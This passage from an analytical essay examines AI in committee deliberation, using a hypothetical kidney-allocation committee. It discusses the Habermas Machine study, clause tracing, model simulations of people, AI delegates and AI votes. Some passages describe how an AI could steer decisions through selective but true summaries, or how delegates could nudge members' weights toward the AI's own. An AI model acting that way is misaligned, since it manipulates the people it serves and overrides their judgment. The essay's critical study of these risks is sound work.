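The lower bound also uses tasks with separate inputs, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. In kidney cases, though, once the committee and the AI settle how much a year of waiting counts, they have settled it for every pair of patients. Nayebi recommends being selective about which tasks require agreement, and this gives the committee a reason to discuss weights before individual patients.

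### From shared forecasts to shared objectives

None of these results shows that the two sides will agree on the weights. In the protocols, each case ends when both parties learn the outcome, but the outcome doesn't show how much waiting should count. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes a version in which the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, with a limit of 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 at the values used above. But this version assumes that both use the same utility function, which rates how good the doctor considers each treatment under each outcome. Nayebi similarly assumes that the AI should align with something the person already prefers. In both cases, the two sides can disagree only about the facts.

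Even when the committee and its AI accept the same forecasts for Patients C and D, the committee's weights favour D and the AI's favour C. Each can know the other's scores, and know that the other knows them, without contradiction. Aumann's proof doesn't apply here because it requires both parties to average the same quantity over the same cases, and the committee's and the AI's scores are different quantities.

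They could compromise on a weight of 0.6 for each year of waiting, halfway between the committee's 1 and the AI's 0.2. C and D would then tie at 9.6 points. A compromise may be fair between people with equal standing, but the AI is not entitled to an equal say, and the midpoint is not evidence about how much waiting matters.

The theorem becomes relevant again if the AI estimates the committee's weight instead of applying its own, because that weight is a fact about the committee that its choices give evidence of. The committee's choices in the earlier examples put its weight between 0.6 and 1.33. The AI could ask about a pair of patients chosen to split that range in half. Three such questions would narrow the range to less than a tenth of a point, if the committee adds up points and answers consistently. The committee could check the result by predicting its own choices on new pairs and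 comparing its predictions with the AI's.

Some philosophers would say there is also a fact about how much waiting should count, whatever the committee thinks. If so, the committee and the AI could both be estimating it, and ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs would have to agree. This would help little in practice, because nobody could check whether either side was calibrated, and people who disagree about fairness often have different starting beliefs about it.

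To estimate the committee's weight, the AI also has to assume that the weight stays the same while the two sides talk. In the earlier example, the committee lowered its weight from 1 to 0.5 after reconsidering its choice of D. An AI that had correctly estimated 1 would then have to start its estimate again.

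## AI in group deliberation

An AI can estimate the weight a committee gives to waiting time only if the committee has one. Suppose a committee has three members, who each give 1 point per year of life gained but disagree about how many points to give per year of waiting. As before, Patient C would gain nine years of life and has waited one year, while Patient D would gain six and has waited six.

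| | Points per year waited | C's score | D's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 9.25 | 7.5 | C |
| Ben | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | C |
| Chloe | 1.25 | 10.25 | 13.5 | D |
| Average weight | 0.67 | 9.67 | 10 | D |

C wins two to one if the members vote, but D wins if they average their weights, because Chloe prefers D by more points than Ana and Ben together prefer C.

Averaging takes account of how strongly members feel, but it also rewards exaggeration. If Chloe's true weight were 0.9, averaging honest answers would choose C, and she could secure the kidney for D by claiming 1.25. The result also depends on the units. Suppose the members instead give 1 point per year waited and state how many points a year gained is worth. The same three opinions become 4, 2 and 0.8 points, the average is about 2.27, and C now wins by 21.4 to 19.6.

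The middle weight, Ben's 0.5, avoids both problems. If the members disagree only about the weight for waiting, using the middle one always leads to the same patient as a majority vote. But it doesn't reflect how far Chloe's weight is from the others, even if she is sincere.

An AI that summarises the discussion can therefore affect who gets the kidney without saying anything false. It could report that committee members, on average, give a year of waiting two-thirds the weight of a year of life, which favours D, or that most members give it half the weight or less, which favours C.

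### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for this kind of work is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of democratic debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. It works as a mediator who meets each person separately:

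1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
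5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises that statement. The system drafts and selects revised versions, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The predicting model learned from pairs of statements that people had ranked. It gives each statement a score r for each member, and the chance that she prefers statement i to statement j is

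1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

A lead of one point thus means a 73% chance that she prefers the higher-scoring statement. The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, the rule gives priority to the larger majorities. It also prevents two nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.

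### What the experiments found

In one experiment, 439 people worked in 75 groups, each with one member chosen at random to act as mediator. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

The machine's lead over the human mediators was modest, and the mediators weren't professionals. They had some training and the promise of a bonus, but nobody criticised their drafts so that they could improve them. According to the article's summary, outside judges rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges found those statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion, but there was no reliable difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority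 view.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements the machine wrote with and without those critiques. The groups preferred the statements written with the critiques.

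People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous one scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

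Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. These groups also wrote no critiques, so the extra thinking that critiques require may account for some of the difference. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that a good shared statement matters more than who writes it.

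Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave each side. They converted every text into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of members on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers see the increase as protection against a tyranny of the majority, while *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes it as a tendency to over-weight minority views. Someone who thinks every member should count equally could reasonably object.

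The measure records how far a statement leans towards one side, but not whether it keeps that side's reasons. This matters for the kidney committee because a statement could lean towards D and still leave out Chloe's argument that the people who have waited longest have the fairest claim.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, in three weekly sessions on nine questions. The groups again converged, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Either good arguments or a slant in the machine's statements could have caused these shared shifts. The researchers found no reliable link between the slant of the statements and the shifts (p = 0.15), which is weak evidence that no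 link existed. The same team ran this test, so it is not an independent replication.

The machine used a language model from 2022. When the researchers gave the task to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model, using only instructions, it seemed to do worse than their smaller, specially trained system. A committee therefore shouldn't assume that a newer chatbot would do better without special training.

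### What an agreed statement can hide

All three committee members could endorse the statement "We should consider both expected benefit and time spent waiting, and treat every patient fairly". The statement is compatible with giving waiting time any weight, so it doesn't help them choose between C and D. A system that searches for the statement with the most approval may tend to select statements like this.

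Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine's design makes agreement the necessary end of a discussion. On this account, Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement but accepted that they might not reach it. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) also uses Habermas's theory to question what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

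Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. Their outside judges also found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', so vagueness does not explain why participants preferred them.

Palomo Hernández is right that the procedure always produces a winner, since a ranked vote picks a statement even if everyone dislikes all of them. This is easy to change because members already rate how strongly they endorse each statement. A committee could set a minimum rating and, if no statement reached it, record that the members had failed to agree.

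There may still be a trade-off between a statement that represents everyone and one that people can act on. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into one statement, and none was best at both. The study used only ten discussions, with language models as the judges, but the kidney example suggests why the result might hold more widely. "Give a year of waiting half the weight of a year gained" settles the choice between C and D, but only Ben fully agrees with it. The committee should therefore check which patient each draft favours, because members can agree on a draft that favours neither without agreeing on the decision.

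### Predicting approval and weighing reasons

The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting who will like them. If Ana and Ben both believe a false rumour that D has missed appointments, a statement that repeats it may win because they will like it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They recommend using the machine as part of a larger process, and citizens' assemblies often hear from experts.

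Palomo Hernández's deeper objection is that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed inputs, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. Members also never answer one another, so Chloe can't ask Ana why she gives waiting so little weight.

The reply is that people do the weighing, since they read and criticise the statements and have the final vote, while the predictions only determine which drafts they see. Participants also reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds, but this doesn't show that they moved because of reasons. A group statement also shows a member what her colleagues will accept, and she may shift to fit in. The researchers could separate these effects by showing some groups a statement of the group's position with the reasons removed. If those groups converged just as much, the reasons were probably not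 responsible.

Writing in private also prevents anyone from dominating the discussion and lets a junior member disagree with the chair. But people lose non-verbal cues and a chance to build relationships, as Tessler and colleagues accept. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the study, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

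### Tracing and contesting a statement

A group member who reads only the AI's final statement will notice if her own argument is missing, but she can't see what the AI left out of other members' opinions, including points that might have changed her mind.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. Software would first look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause, then remove a contribution and regenerate the clause to see whether it changes. Members could ask where a clause came from or what happened to their own contribution. Each statement would also have to list any unresolved conflicts of values.

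Members could challenge a clause in the draft that misrepresented them. In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, their main point. One of the 12 challenges the clause, the system offers three alternatives, and she picks one.

The example also shows a weakness in the rule for forcing the group to reconsider a statement, which requires objections from a suggested 20% of members, or 40 out of 200. The 12 could challenge the wording but would need 28 others to join them to force a reconsideration. On the three-member kidney committee, one member would be enough.

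Tracing may also discourage people from speaking freely, as Zaghouani acknowledges, and nobody has yet tested the whole framework. A committee of three could get much of the benefit more simply. After each member has written an opinion, they could all read the three opinions alongside the AI's draft and mark anything important that is missing. This would be impossible with thousands of contributors, so tracing would be much more useful there.

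### Models standing in for people

An organiser who lacks time to collect everyone's opinion might have language models simulate the group. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models reproduce a group's choice. In the study, 748 people worked in groups of four on Lost at Sea, a survival exercise. Each group held a discussion, members said how willing they were to lead, and the group elected one of the two most willing. The leader's score on a task determined the group's reward. Because everyone did the task, the researchers could tell whether the group had picked its best performer.

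In 88 groups, members could see one another's names, pronouns and chosen avatars. These groups elected male leaders 65% of the time, although half the members were men and men did no better on the task. On average, the leader scored 14.5% lower than the group's best performer. In the other 99 groups, members appeared as animals such as "Bear", and the proportion of male leaders fell to 55%, which could easily be chance.

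The researchers then built a matching group of model agents for each human group, gave each agent one person's profile and the transcript of the real discussion, and had the agents vote. With identities visible, groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agents elected the same leader as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Like the humans, they also tended to pass over the best performer. Groups of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 agents rarely matched the human choice, but the leaders they elected scored only about 2% below the best agent in their group.

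Qian and colleagues say that Gemini mirrored human bias, while Claude masked it and chose on merit. The claim about Claude is doubtful because Claude's groups had so many ties for first place that they could choose a top scorer without being good at recognising merit. In 93% of its groups with visible identities, at least one man and one person who was not a man shared the top score, compared with 36% of the human groups.

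The results give a stronger reason not to let models stand in for particular people. Even Gemini's choice of leader differed from the human group's more than half the time. When the researchers removed the personal profiles, the match with human choices disappeared, even though the agents could still read the full discussion. The agents seem to have relied more on who people were than on what they said. If a hospital replaced Chloe with a model that knew her age, gender and job, the model's vote might reflect what it associates with people like her rather than her own views about waiting.

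The models were small and dated from early 2025, and larger models with fuller profiles might do better. The agents also only judged a human discussion. When the researchers had models generate the discussion, it developed in ways the human ones had not. A simulated committee might still help a hospital rehearse a meeting or find objections it had missed, but it can't show what the real committee would decide.

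### An AI delegate

A delegate differs from a simulation because the person it represents can instruct and correct it. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join discussions in the user's absence, write an opinion for them and rank the group statements that other agents propose. The user can edit anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its actions to review.

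The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison between notes and interviews is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. But it fits the earlier finding by Russo and colleagues that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do.

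Delegates built on the same AI model can change the result of a vote. Suppose three members put weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on waiting, so D beats C by two votes to one. If each member's delegate shifts that weight halfway towards the AI's own weight of 0.2, the weights become 0.55, 0.5 and 0.3, and C wins unanimously. Three people's mistakes might cancel out, but these delegates may all err in the same direction. The unanimous result would also look more convincing than the members' real split.

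Low and colleagues describe a standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which a delegate represents someone well if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with that person present. A delegate can meet this standard in one case and still have the person's weights wrong. If Ana's delegate gave waiting time a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25, C would still beat D, but a patient who had waited longer than D might wrongly get the delegate's vote. A member who learns of a mistake from her weekly email can still correct it in a public discussion that stays open, but not after a kidney has been transplanted. For decisions like the transplant, a delegate should at most prepare a vote for the member to confirm.

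### An AI vote

A hospital could instead give an AI a vote. On a committee with four human members, the AI would decide every case in which they split evenly. If each member voted independently and was equally likely to favour either patient, they would split evenly in 37.5% of cases (6 of the 16 possible combinations of votes). A fifth human member would have the same power, but the AI may also have influenced the other votes through its arguments, and the same model could hold a seat at many hospitals.

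A tie-breaking rule that the committee's members chose in advance would be easier to defend than an AI vote. The best argument for an AI vote is that it could represent people who aren't in the room, such as patients on the waiting list. But if the hospital knows how those people would weigh the criteria, it can put those weights into the committee's rule openly, where anyone can dispute them. Otherwise, the AI's vote represents whatever priorities its training produced.

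### Legitimacy for those who lost

Chloe and D's family both have reason to object if C receives the kidney. Chloe can accept being outvoted if she had an equal say and the committee chose majority voting before it saw the files. Once the members know the patients, each can work out which rule favours their choice. An AI could help by showing how voting, averaging and taking the middle weight would decide invented cases, so that the members could choose a rule without knowing whom it would help.

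An equal vote may not be enough if the same person always loses. Under majority voting, Chloe loses every time she disagrees with both colleagues. Averaging would give her some influence over which patients are chosen, but it has the problems of exaggeration and units. The committee could also review its rule every year, using a record of when she dissented and why. An AI summary that reported only the agreed position would leave out her dissents.

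Palomo Hernández argues that legitimacy depends on procedure as well as results. People must be able to challenge the decision, the choice of question and the procedure itself. In the *Science* experiments, the researchers chose the questions with the help of a language model, and the participants couldn't change how the machine worked. That is normal for an experiment, but a hospital would have to let its committee change both the questions and how the machine works.

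The experiments also can't show whether people would accept a decision that went against them, because none of the statements took anything away from anyone. Zaghouani proposes a trial that would measure perceived legitimacy separately from approval of the text. It would compare human facilitators, AI mediation alone, and AI mediation with tracing and challenges, with about 150 people in each group. Such a trial would be useful to the kidney committee only if some participants lost something because of the decisions and the trial reported their answers separately.

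D's family never had a vote, so the fairness of the voting rule means less to them. They need to know how much weight waiting time was given, who decided that, and what was in D's file. If the file recorded six years of waiting when he had waited eight, they should be able to get it corrected before the committee considers the next kidney.
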